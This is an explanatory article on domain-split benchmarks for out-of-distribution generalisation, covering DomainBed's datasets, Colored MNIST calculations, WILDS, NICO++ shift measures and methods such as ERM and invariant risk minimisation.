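# DomainBed and other domain-split benchmarks for out-of-distribution generalisation: how they work and what their scores show

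## Background: training on several domains and testing on an unseen one

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to predict well on data that differ systematically from its training data. Domain-split benchmarks measure this ability using datasets whose examples come from several sources, or domains, such as different cameras, hospitals or styles of picture. A researcher trains a model on all the domains but one and tests it on the one left out. DomainBed is a prominent software testbed that collects such datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* to find out how useful methods designed for changing data are in practice.

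### A classifier at a new camera

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a neural network to name the animals in images from ten such cameras in the American Southwest. The network's top prediction was wrong for 19.06% of other images from the same cameras and 41.04% of images from nine other cameras in the region. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so the researchers thought a change in class proportions probably did not explain the higher error rate.

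Each camera here is a domain, sometimes called an environment. A domain is one source or condition of data collection, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on unseen examples from the training domains, which was about 81% in this case. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on the test domain, which is held out of training. It was about 59% for the nine new cameras combined.

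The network may have done worse at new cameras because it had learned the backgrounds, since a fixed camera photographs the same rocks and bushes every day. Beery and colleagues cropped their images to the animals and trained again. Error fell to 8.14% at the old cameras and 19.56% at the new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that background mattered, but error was still more than twice as high at the new cameras. A cropped image keeps the camera's lighting and viewpoint and some of the scenery, so the experiment cannot separate these influences.

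A spurious feature predicts the label in some domains, but its relation to the label changes in others. Grass, for example, can be a spurious feature for recognising cows. Beery and colleagues gave photographs of cows to a commercial recognition service, which returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for an animal in a pasture. For cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". A handful of photographs is little evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates the kind of error that domain-split benchmarks should expose.

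Newer camera-trap models have the same difficulty. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes a detector of British mammals with a false-negative rate of 0.17% under the conditions tested, but warns that this figure does not show how the detector would perform at a new site or with a new type of camera. It adds that such models tend to learn features of the cameras as much as features of the animals. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark for wildlife that damages crops in Japan, still lists the loss of accuracy at unseen locations as a central challenge. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) concludes that users need results from unseen sites before they deploy a model, because a random split of the images puts every camera in both the training and test sets.

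### The formal setup

Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, define a domain as a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Suppose there are $d$ training domains. Domain $e$ supplies a labelled dataset of $n_e$ examples $(x_i^e, y_i^e)$, drawn independently from its distribution $P^e$. A predictor $f$ maps an input to a label, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how bad each prediction is. The risk of $f$ on domain $e$ is its expected loss there:

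$$R^e(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^e}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Domain generalisation is the task of using the $d$ labelled datasets to find a predictor $f$ with low risk $R^{d+1}(f)$ on another domain whose data are not available during training.

The baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training on the pooled data. It chooses, from the predictors that the network can express, the one with the lowest average loss:

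$$\hat f_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\arg\min_{f}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\ell\big(f(x_i^e),y_i^e\big),\qquad n=\sum_{e=1}^{d}n_e .$$

Pooling discards the domain labels. With plenty of data, the quantity that ERM minimises approaches a weighted average of the training-domain risks, in which a camera with twice as many images has twice the weight. ERM can rely on any feature that lowers this average, whether or not it would help at an unseen camera. Competing methods try to use the domain labels.

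Domain generalisation has a close relative in domain adaptation. The table compares the data that four learning problems provide.

| Learning problem | Data available in training | Data for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised learning | Labelled examples from one domain | New examples from that domain |
| Multitask learning | Labelled examples from domains $1,\dots,d$ | New examples from the same domains |
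| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled examples from domains $1,\dots,d$ and unlabelled ones from domain $d+1$ | Examples from domain $d+1$ |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled examples from domains $1,\dots,d$ | Examples from domain $d+1$ |

Whether a method uses unlabelled examples from the test domain matters in practice. Flow cytometry, for example, measures physical and chemical properties of single cells in a blood sample. Each patient is a domain, and the task is to pick out cells of a certain type. With domain adaptation, a laboratory would have to refit the classifier for every new patient, which Muandet and colleagues point out can take too long for medical diagnosis. Domain generalisation aims for one classifier that works on new patients without retraining, but it has to be trained without any data showing how their cells differ.

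### What can change between domains

A joint distribution factorises as $P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, and either factor can change. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while the dependence of labels on inputs, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. Flow cytometry roughly fits this description, since the mixture of cells varies from patient to patient but a cell with given chemical attributes is of the same type in every patient. Concept shift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. For example, fever and chills make malaria a likely diagnosis in one country and an unlikely one in another, so the same symptoms should lead to different predictions.

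Covariate shift leaves $P(Y\mid X)$ unchanged, but Muandet and colleagues explain that it can still harm a learning algorithm that cannot represent this relation perfectly. Training makes the algorithm's approximation good where training inputs are common, and most of a new domain's inputs may lie elsewhere.

Whether a shift is covariate shift or concept shift also depends on what one takes as the input. If the full photograph determines the species in the same way at every camera, the cameras differ only by covariate shift. But scrub may appear mostly behind coyotes at one camera and mostly behind bobcats at another, so the probability of "coyote" given scrub changes between them. The same shift is then concept shift when the input is the background alone, which makes the background a spurious feature. An invariant predictor avoids this problem by relying only on features whose relation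 to the label is the same in every domain, which means using a representation $\Phi(X)$ for which $P(Y\mid\Phi(X))$ does not vary with the domain.

Benchmarks differ in which shift they contain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz identify the synthetic Colored MNIST as the only one of DomainBed's seven datasets in which the domain influences the true relation between image and label. They judge that in the other six the domain changes the images but probably does not affect how an image should be labelled.

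### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Two predictors can agree on every image the training cameras could produce and disagree on the images from a new camera. One might go by the shape of the animal and the other by a patch of vegetation that happens to match the species perfectly at all the training cameras. Their training losses are equal and would stay equal with more images from the same cameras. The first predictor could always be right at one new camera, and the second could always be right at another with the same images but different labels. A biologist would dismiss the second camera as absurd, but only by using knowledge about animals that the training data do not contain.

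Something must therefore stay the same between training and test, and the researcher has to assume what it is. *Respecting Domain Relations* (2020) states that the shift between source and target cannot be inferred without target data. Even ERM assumes that training and test examples follow the same distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call all such assumptions untestable and compare them to a scientific theory such as Newton's gravitation, which can survive attempts to falsify it but can never be proved.

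Training domains can still refute some candidates. The clearest account of how comes from the statistics of causal inference. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that there is a set $S^*$ of input variables for which

$$Y^e=g(X^e_{S^*},\varepsilon^e)$$

holds in every environment $e$, with the same function $g$ and with noise $\varepsilon^e$ that has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of $X^e_{S^*}$. This amounts to requiring that the distribution of $Y$ given $X_{S^*}$ be identical across environments. The direct causes of $Y$ form such a set, provided that no intervention acts on $Y$ itself.

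Their procedure tests each candidate set of variables and rejects those whose relation to $Y$ differs between the observed environments. For example, in data from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of one gene varied more under intervention than without it, which ruled out the empty set of predictors. Once they accounted for the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing that gene passed. Several sets can pass at once, so passing doesn't show that a set is correct. If all environments are identical and the variables are jointly Gaussian, every set passes. Peters and colleagues therefore keep only the variables common to all the sets that pass. The procedure rejects more candidates when the environments are more varied, but a set that passes in all the observed environments may still fail in a new one.

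Methods for neural networks have the same limit. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) reports that algorithms usually make a network's internal representations similar across the training domains, but not between the training and test domains. Even making them similar across all the domains would not be enough, because the network could represent coyotes from one camera the same way as bobcats from another.

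One popular pair of weaker assumptions is covariate shift and the existence of a classifier that is nearly perfect on both the training and the test domain. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) cites a 2010 proof that this pair does not guarantee success even in domain adaptation, where the learner has unlabelled test data.

Another approach is to assume that training and test domains are drawn independently from one distribution over domains. Under this assumption, *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) proves that its method approaches the lowest average risk attainable on new domains, with no further conditions on what the domains look like. This result is more general, but it still depends on an untestable assumption, now about how domains are sampled rather than how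 examples are. The bound on the gap between average training loss and expected loss on a new domain shrinks with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training domains, so it offers little for a benchmark with a handful of hand-picked domains. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) similarly criticises guarantees that require "sufficient and diverse" training domains, a condition it considers impractical.

### From dataset bias to DomainBed

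Computer vision researchers were concerned about these failures before the present generation of neural networks. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to guess which of twelve well-known image collections a picture came from, and it was right 39% of the time, against 8% for chance. They then trained recognisers for cars on one collection and tested them on others. Average precision, a score for ranking images with cars above images without, fell from 53.4% on a recogniser's own collection to 27.5% on the rest. The causes they suspected included how the collectors selected pictures, how photographers framed objects and how annotators understood the labels. Larger collections can still be told apart. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, which later repeated the guessing experiment, reports that modern networks distinguish three large datasets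 with 84.7% accuracy, against 33% for chance.

Torralba and Efros regarded their collections as flawed representations of a single visual world. In the same year, Blanchard, Lee and Scott, in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, took differences between sources as given and made prediction on a new source the goal. They trained on blood samples from ten people and tested on samples from 25 others. Their predictor needed no retraining for a new patient, but it used that patient's unlabelled cells when making predictions, so the problem was slightly easier than DomainBed's. On this one small dataset, their method, the first designed for the problem, misclassified 2.29% of cells, compared with 2.32% for a classifier trained on the pooled data.

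Muandet and colleagues coined the term "domain generalisation" in 2013 and proposed a method that transforms the inputs to make the domains similar while keeping the information about the label. Peters and colleagues contributed the other main idea, which is to look for features whose relation to the label is stable across domains, even if the distribution of the features themselves varies.

Dozens of methods followed, and their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in the conference version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, reviewed a hundred articles and found that new algorithms appeared every year with different datasets, network architectures and rules for selecting the final model. Some articles did not explain how hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that are not learned in training) were chosen, so readers could not rule out that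 the test domain had guided the choice. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, published average accuracies ranged from 69.2% for a 2017 method to 87.8% for a 2020 one. Larger networks or more careful tuning could explain part of this rise, but the published figures alone could not show how much. To make results comparable, DomainBed ran fourteen algorithms, including ERM, on seven datasets with the same code, tuning budget and three model-selection rules.

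## Building a dataset out of separate domains

Shared code and a shared tuning budget make a comparison of algorithms fair, but the datasets determine what it measures. Whoever builds a dataset has to decide what counts as a domain, and that decision determines which features remain reliable in the test domain.

### The choices a builder makes

Splitting a dataset at random does not produce useful domains. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) points out that random subsets follow the same distribution. A method that relies on differences between domains therefore has none to use. Splitting by an arbitrary variable creates differences, but it can also destroy the stable relation the method is meant to learn. Suppose one domain contains all the camera-trap images that biologists flagged for a second look. If biologists flag doubtful coyotes more often than doubtful bobcats, the same blurred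 outline is more likely to be a coyote in that domain than in the other, so even the animal's shape has no stable relation to the label.

Dataset builders therefore start from a specific source of variation, which they either create or find. If they create it by rotating or recolouring images, they know in advance which features will carry over to the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz see this as a reason to restrict the methods, because training on extra rotated copies when the domains differ by rotation would use advance knowledge of how the test domain differs. With collected domains, such as photographs and sketches, nobody knows exactly what varies, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider it fair for methods to use general knowledge about images.

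Collected domains take work to find and label, so datasets tend to have few. No dataset in DomainBed has more than six domains, and most have four, which leaves three training domains for a method to compare when one is held out for testing. The domains also need the same classes, because a model cannot learn a label that is absent from its training data. Builders usually keep only the classes that every source covers, which may leave only a few.

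The last choice is whether the same item may appear in several domains. Showing each item under every condition isolates the effect of the condition, but it also lets a model do well by recognising the item, which will not help with new items under new conditions.

### The seven datasets in DomainBed

The table lists the versions of the datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used. The two synthetic datasets are built from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

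| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 rates of agreement between colour and label | 2 | 70,000 | Relation of colour to label |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles: 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 10 | 70,000 | Orientation |
| VLCS | Caltech-101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | 5 | 10,729 | Collectors' choice and framing of photographs |
| PACS | Art paintings, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 7 | 9,991 | Style |
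| Office-Home | Art, clipart, product, real | 65 | 15,588 | Style and background |
| Terra Incognita | 4 camera locations | 10 | 24,788 | Background, lighting, viewpoint, mix of species |
| DomainNet | Clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 345 | 586,575 | Style |

Rotated MNIST shows why recurring items matter. The usual version takes 1,000 digits and rotates each one by all six angles, so every test digit has already appeared in training at the five other angles. A network that has seen a particular handwritten 4 at 60 degrees may recognise that same 4 at 75. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard this as leaking test data. They also object that such a small training set makes the task harder in an unrealistic way. Their version divides all the MNIST digits evenly among the six angles, with about 11,700 different digits at each.

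The change removes the leak but makes older results hard to compare with new ones. ERM scored 98.0% on the new version, while the previous best was 97.2%, from a method called DIVA. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list the larger training set among the likely reasons for the higher score. The remaining shift is mild. Four of the six angles lie between two training angles when held out for testing, and ERM scored 98.8% or 98.9% on those. At 0 and 75 degrees, where it had to extrapolate, it scored 95.9% and 96.4%.

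VLCS combines four collections of photographs and takes its name from their initials. *Discriminative Domain-Invariant Adversarial Network for Deep Domain Generalization* (2021) lists their five shared classes as bird, car, chair, dog and person. The domains differ because people assembled the collections in different ways, a source of bias that Torralba and Efros had measured.

*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) argued that generalising between collections of photographs had become too easy a test, because features from deep networks already bridged much of the gap. Simply training a pretrained network on the pooled domains matched or beat purpose-built methods. The paper also questioned the practical need for such generalisation, since photographs are plentiful and anyone who needs a classifier for a new kind of photograph could collect some.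 Sketches, or paintings in a given style, may be too rare to train on, regardless of the effort put into collecting them.

Li and colleagues built PACS to address both complaints. They took images from Caltech256, Sketchy, TU-Berlin and Google Images and kept the classes that all four shared. Caltech256 alone has 256 categories, but only seven were left: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. To compare PACS with VLCS, they averaged a network's features over each domain and calculated how far the averages for the training domains diverged from the average for the test domain. The divergence was clearly larger for PACS. Their second measure of difficulty was the gap in accuracy on a domain between a model trained on that domain and one trained on the others.

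That gap is a better guide to the size of a shift than accuracy on the test domain. In DomainBed, ERM scored 77.5% on VLCS and 85.5% on PACS, although the domains in PACS differ more from each other. The photographs in VLCS may be harder to classify, even for a model trained on the same collection.

PACS was motivated by the scarcity of sketches, but they are its largest domain. It contains 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches, according to *Fuse and Attend* (2022). Each domain takes a turn as the test domain, so a quarter of the evaluation consists of learning from paintings, cartoons and sketches to classify photographs, the reverse of the problem that Li and colleagues described. The amount of training data also varies, from 6,062 images when sketches are the test domain to 8,321 when photographs are, before any division into training and validation sets.

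Office-Home and DomainNet apply the same idea to more classes. Office-Home covers 65 kinds of office and household objects. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes Office-Home's domains as artistic images in various styles, clipart, pictures of products without a background, and photographs from an ordinary camera. Office-Home has only about 60 images per class in each domain, the fewest of DomainBed's seven datasets. DomainNet holds roughly three-quarters of the images in DomainBed but counts for one-seventh of the average score, because that average weights the datasets equally.

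Terra Incognita comes from the practical task of identifying animals in camera images. Beery and colleagues had 243,187 images from 140 camera locations and chose 20 locations in the American Southwest at random. They labelled the 57,868 images from these locations as empty or as one of 15 classes. They kept to one region so that the species would stay the same while the backgrounds changed. DomainBed uses four of the locations and ten classes.

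The smaller version lacks two of the original's safeguards. The first was to test on nine locations together. Beery and colleagues report that each location has its own mix of species, but the differences evened out across the nine. DomainBed tests on one location at a time, so a change in class proportions may account for part of the lost accuracy.

The other safeguard is against near-duplicates. A camera trap takes up to five frames at about one per second, and Beery and colleagues did not split a burst between the training and validation sets. They also took training images from even days and in-distribution test images from odd days. DomainBed, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it, pools the images and splits each domain at random. Unless something keeps the bursts together, the validation set will contain near-copies of training images. This doesn't affect accuracy on the test domain,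 but it makes in-distribution accuracy, which many researchers use to select models, look too high.

Other versions of Terra Incognita are in use. *WildIng* (2026) uses one with 16 classes, alongside images from the Serengeti, to study shifts between continents. A score on "Terra Incognita" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of locations and classes.

### Working through Colored MNIST

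Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets whose builders fixed the strength of a spurious feature, so one can calculate what each strategy should score. The recipe in *Invariant Risk Minimization* has three steps:

1. Give digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 0.25.
3. Colour the image red if the label is now 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colour with a probability that depends on the domain: 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9.

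Colour therefore agrees with the final label 90%, 80% or 10% of the time. The design needs the label noise because, without it, the shape of the digit would predict the label perfectly, and using colour would do little to improve predictions in ordinary training.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for which half of the digits it belongs to and one for its colour. A shape rule, which predicts the label from the digit, is right whenever noise has not flipped the label, so it scores 75% in every domain. A colour rule, which predicts 1 for red and 0 for green, scores 90%, 80% and 10% in the three domains.

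In the original experiment the 10% domain is always the test domain. On the two training domains pooled in equal amounts, the colour rule scores $(0.90+0.80)/2=85\%$, ten points more than the shape rule. Combining the two bits does not help. When shape and colour point to different labels, the probability that colour is right is

$$\frac{0.85\times 0.25}{0.85\times 0.25+0.15\times 0.75}\approx 0.65,$$

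so the most accurate predictor on the training distribution always sides with colour. It then scores 10% on the test domain, where a coin toss would score 50%. In the experiment, ERM scored 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. A network that saw only greyscale versions of the images scored 73.0% on the test domain, close to the 75% ceiling for a predictor that ignores colour.

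DomainBed changes the problem by using each domain in turn as the test domain. When the 90% domain is held out, the training data come from the 80% and 10% domains, so colour agrees with the label in only $(0.80+0.10)/2=45\%$ of the pooled data. Predicting the label opposite to the one colour indicates would be right 55% of the time, much less often than going by shape. Shape also outweighs colour whenever the two conflict, so the shape rule is the best predictor on the training distribution. When the 80% domain is held out, colour agrees with the label exactly half the time, which makes it useless on the pooled data. In both cases ERM should learn the shape rule without domain labels.

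The per-domain results in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's appendix closely match this calculation. The ERM figures are for models selected by accuracy on the training domains.

| Test domain | Colour–label agreement in the training data | Best rule on the training data | Expected accuracy of that rule on the test domain | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | Shape | 75% | 71.7% |
| 80% | 50% | Shape | 75% | 72.9% |
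| 10% | 85% | Colour | 10% | 10.0% |
| Average | | | 53.3% | 51.5% |

The appendix uses the headings +90%, +80% and −90% for the domains, where −90% means that colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time. Its description of the dataset instead gives the values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The headings fit the original recipe and the rates of agreement given in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), which are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1.

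Only one of the three rotations tests whether a method relies on colour, but the reported score averages all three. ERM's accuracy was nowhere near 50% on any of the test domains, yet its average was 51.5%, which looks like guessing on a two-class task. A method that ignored colour would score up to 65 points higher than ERM on the 10% domain and almost the same on the other two. Its Colored MNIST average would be about 22 points higher, and its DomainBed average over seven datasets about three points higher.

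The average can even reward reliance on colour, which Colored MNIST was designed to penalise. Thirteen of the fourteen algorithms scored between 70.9% and 73.1% on the 90% domain, while adaptive risk minimisation (ARM) scored 82.0%. No predictor that uses shape alone can be expected to exceed 75% there, so ARM must have used colour. ARM adjusts its predictions to a summary of the images it receives, and this summary probably showed how often red went with high digits, and so whether colour was a reliable cue. On the 10% domain ARM scored 10.2%, no better than the rest, but it still had the highest average across the dataset, 56.2%. No other algorithm exceeded 52.1%.

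### The realism objection and WILDS

Classifying red and green digits has little practical use, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had similar doubts about the collected datasets. They remark that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect and label a small set of them, and they ask why anyone should expect a network trained only on realistic photographs to recognise cartoons. The question is a little unfair to PACS, where a model tested on cartoons has also trained on paintings and sketches, but the practical point about labelling holds. The scarcity argument of Li and colleagues applies to a rare style of painting, but it is much weaker for cartoons, which are easy to find. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more useful tests.

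Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built the *WILDS* benchmark around this objection. They accept that recoloured digits and splits by style are good for controlled experiments, because each isolates one well-defined shift. But they worry that robustness to one shift may not carry over to another, and cite work in which a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images. A researcher who developed methods only on PACS could therefore produce one that makes a deployed system worse.

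WILDS consists of ten datasets from applications, which Koh and colleagues selected and adapted with specialists in each field. They set three conditions. The shift had to cause a large drop in performance. The split and the measure of success had to reflect a real use. And the training data had to come from several labelled domains, so that a method had some means of learning what varies. Three of the datasets show how this works:

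- **Camera traps.** iWildCam2020-WILDS has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras, with 182 species as classes. More than 200 of the cameras are in the training set, and the test cameras are all new. The score is macro F1, which gives every species equal weight, because rare and endangered animals are the most important to monitor.
- **Hospitals.** Camelyon17-WILDS has 455,954 small patches cut from images of lymph-node tissue at five hospitals. The task is to say whether a patch contains tumour. Hospitals differ in their patients, in how they stain the tissue and in how they scan it, and earlier work on similar data points to staining as the main difference.
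- **Satellite images.** FMoW-WILDS has 523,846 images in 62 categories of building and land use. Models train on images from before 2013 and face test images from 2016 or later. The score is accuracy in the worst of five world regions, which for the baseline was Africa, at 32.8%.

The satellite dataset includes a problem that DomainBed does not. All five regions appear in training, but some, such as Africa, supply far fewer images than others. Koh and colleagues use the term "subpopulation shift" for a change in the proportions of domains already seen in training. They combine it with domain generalisation over time, arguing that a real user of satellite images would face both.

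WILDS also has a standard division into training and test domains for each dataset, instead of rotating the test domain as DomainBed does. A builder who knows the application can choose the division that matters. This avoids tests of no practical use, such as training on images from 2016 to predict land use in 2005, or the two uninformative rotations of Colored MNIST. However, the result then depends on one choice of test domains, which may be unusually easy or hard.

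WILDS includes only shifts that cause a drop in performance, which introduces a selection effect. Koh and colleagues examined other real shifts and left them out because ordinary training was enough to handle them. These included recognising objects in driving scenes from new locations and judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews written by new users. Leaving them out is reasonable for a benchmark meant to compare remedies, but it means WILDS cannot show how often a change of domain causes trouble in practice.

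### More domains and measured shifts in NICO++

Realistic data can still come from very few domains. Camelyon17-WILDS, for example, covers five hospitals. In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues mainly object to this shortage of domains. They regard leave-one-domain-out evaluation as a compromise that researchers accept because PACS, VLCS and Office-Home have only four domains each. A deployed model will receive many kinds of data, so they want to train a model once and test it on several unseen domains.

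Zhang and colleagues' dataset contains photographs of 80 categories, including animals, plants and vehicles. Ten common domains apply to every category: grass, water, rock, sand, autumn, winter, indoor, outdoor, dim and dark. Each category also has ten domains of its own, which may be defined by an action, a colour, a camera angle or an accompanying object. The researchers entered more than 32,000 combinations of category and context into search engines, using phrases such as "dog sitting on grass". They downloaded over a million images and kept the 232,400 for which two annotators agreed on both category and domain. In the standard evaluation, a model is trained on four common domains and tested on two others.

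This gives the builder more control over context than assembling a dataset from existing collections, but less than the domain names suggest, because the domains overlap. A dog on grass is usually outdoors, and the photograph may have been taken in autumn. One of the official splits trains on dim, grass, outdoor and water and tests on autumn and rock, so many of the test images probably show conditions that also appear in the training images under a different domain label.

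Zhang and colleagues also proposed a way to measure how much covariate shift and concept shift a dataset contains. They describe each domain by its distribution of inputs and by a labelling function, $f_{\mathrm{tr}}$ for the training domain and $f_{\mathrm{te}}$ for the test domain. Let $L_{\mathrm{tr}}(h_1,h_2)$ be the average loss when one compares the outputs of two predictors on training inputs, and $L_{\mathrm{te}}(h_1,h_2)$ the same on test inputs. Covariate shift is the largest change in this quantity over all pairs of predictors in some class $\mathcal H$:

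$$M_{\mathrm{cov}}=\sup_{h_1,h_2\in\mathcal H}\big|L_{\mathrm{tr}}(h_1,h_2)-L_{\mathrm{te}}(h_1,h_2)\big|.$$

If $\mathcal H$ contains every possible predictor and each disagreement counts as 1, $M_{\mathrm{cov}}$ runs from 0, when the inputs have the same distribution, to 1, when the two domains have no inputs in common. Concept shift is the disagreement between the two labelling functions. One can calculate it on training inputs or on test inputs, and Zhang and colleagues report both the smaller and the larger value:

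$$M^{\min}_{\mathrm{cpt}},\,M^{\max}_{\mathrm{cpt}}=\min,\max\big\{L_{\mathrm{tr}}(f_{\mathrm{tr}},f_{\mathrm{te}}),\;L_{\mathrm{te}}(f_{\mathrm{tr}},f_{\mathrm{te}})\big\}.$$

For a predictor with error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}$ on the training domain and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{te}}$ on the test domain, they prove that

$$M^{\max}_{\mathrm{cpt}}-M_{\mathrm{cov}}-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\mathrm{te}}\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}+M_{\mathrm{cov}}+M^{\min}_{\mathrm{cpt}}.$$

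The proof needs little more than the triangle inequality. A predictor's disagreement with the test labels is at most its disagreement with the training rule plus the disagreement between the two rules, and $M_{\mathrm{cov}}$ limits how far any such quantity can change between the two sets of inputs. The left-hand side matters most to a builder. If the labelling functions differ enough, every predictor that fits the training data must do badly on the test domain, and the benchmark cannot tell good algorithms from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark should have high covariate shift and low concept shift. Their estimates favour their own dataset:

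| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift, smaller value | Concept shift, larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 0.523 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.505 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 |

Covariate shift is higher than in PACS, but the difference is well within the stated uncertainty, so backgrounds appear to change the images about as much as styles do. The difference in concept shift is large but harder to interpret. If Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are right that style does not affect how one should label an image, PACS should have almost no concept shift.

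The conflict probably comes from how Zhang and colleagues estimate the labelling functions, which nobody can observe directly. They use models trained on each domain as substitutes. A model trained on sketches will mislabel many photographs because its training data included none, and the estimate counts those mistakes as a difference in labelling. The limits on accuracy implied by the estimates also suggest that they are too high. For PACS, training and test error would have to add up to at least 21%. ERM in DomainBed misclassified 14.5% of PACS test images on average and only 2.8% of photographs. Zhang and colleagues may have grouped the domains differently, but unless ERM's training error was unusually high, its total error was below the supposed minimum.

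Low concept shift is also a questionable aim for anyone interested in spurious features. When the 10% domain of Colored MNIST is the test domain, the best guess from the whole image follows colour in training and goes against it in testing. The two labelling functions therefore disagree on every image, and concept shift reaches its maximum of 1. Colored MNIST is a very poor benchmark by this standard, even though the shape rule scores 75% in every domain. The measure compares rules for the whole image and does not account for whether some features keep a stable relation to the label.

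A feature can be spurious without concept shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* describes a variant of Colored MNIST in which colour agrees with the label at the same three rates as in the original, but $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in every domain. The correlation comes entirely from which coloured images are included in each domain, much as scrub can appear behind different animals at different cameras.

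The standard NICO++ evaluation largely lacks such correlations, because every category appears in every common domain. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a version in which the domains differ by category. For each category, they randomly pick two dominant domains, which contribute all their images to training; twelve minor domains, which contribute 50 images each; and six domains for testing. Grass might then be a dominant background for cows in training and a test background for dogs, which makes it misleading. In a second version, they choose the domains so that no dominant training background reappears in testing. ERM scored 74.2% with random domains and 78.0% without the misleading backgrounds. The two versions also differ in their training and test images, so the gap of about four points only roughly indicates how much the misleading backgrounds lower accuracy.

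## The methods under test and what they need from the domains

A method can discard a misleading background only if the training domains contain some evidence that it is misleading. The methods in DomainBed use different kinds of evidence, and each relies on an assumption about what stays the same across domains. Most of them split a predictor into two parts, $f=w\circ\Phi$. The representation $\Phi$ turns an input into features, and the classifier $w$, usually the last layer of a network, turns the features into a prediction.

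### A small problem that separates the methods

*Invariant Risk Minimization* contains an example with two inputs and a numerical label, simple enough to solve by hand:

$$X_1\leftarrow \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+\mathcal N(0,1).$$

Here $\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. $X_1$ causes the label, and the label causes $X_2$. The variance is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. In a new domain $X_2$ may change in any way, so only a predictor that ignores it is safe. For instance, a broken sensor might return one million every time.

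Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every domain. Regressing on both inputs gives $X_2$ a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in one training domain and 0.95 in the other. That small difference is the only sign that $X_2$ is unreliable, and ERM does not use it. With squared error and equal weight on the two domains, ERM learns $0.06X_1+0.94X_2$. Its average training error is 0.94, compared with 15 for the safe predictor $X_1$, so a method will drop $X_2$ only if it puts heavy weight on something besides average training error.

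### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires a single classifier to be the best possible one in every training domain, given the representation:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e=1}^{d}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e=1,\dots,d.$$

As before, $R^e$ is the risk on domain $e$ and $d$ is the number of training domains; $\bar w$ ranges over all classifiers that could be put on top of $\Phi$. The problem has two levels because checking a candidate $\Phi$ requires solving a separate training problem in each domain. In the example, a representation that keeps only $X_1$ passes this check because the best coefficient is 1 in both domains, while one that keeps both inputs fails because the best coefficients differ between the domains.

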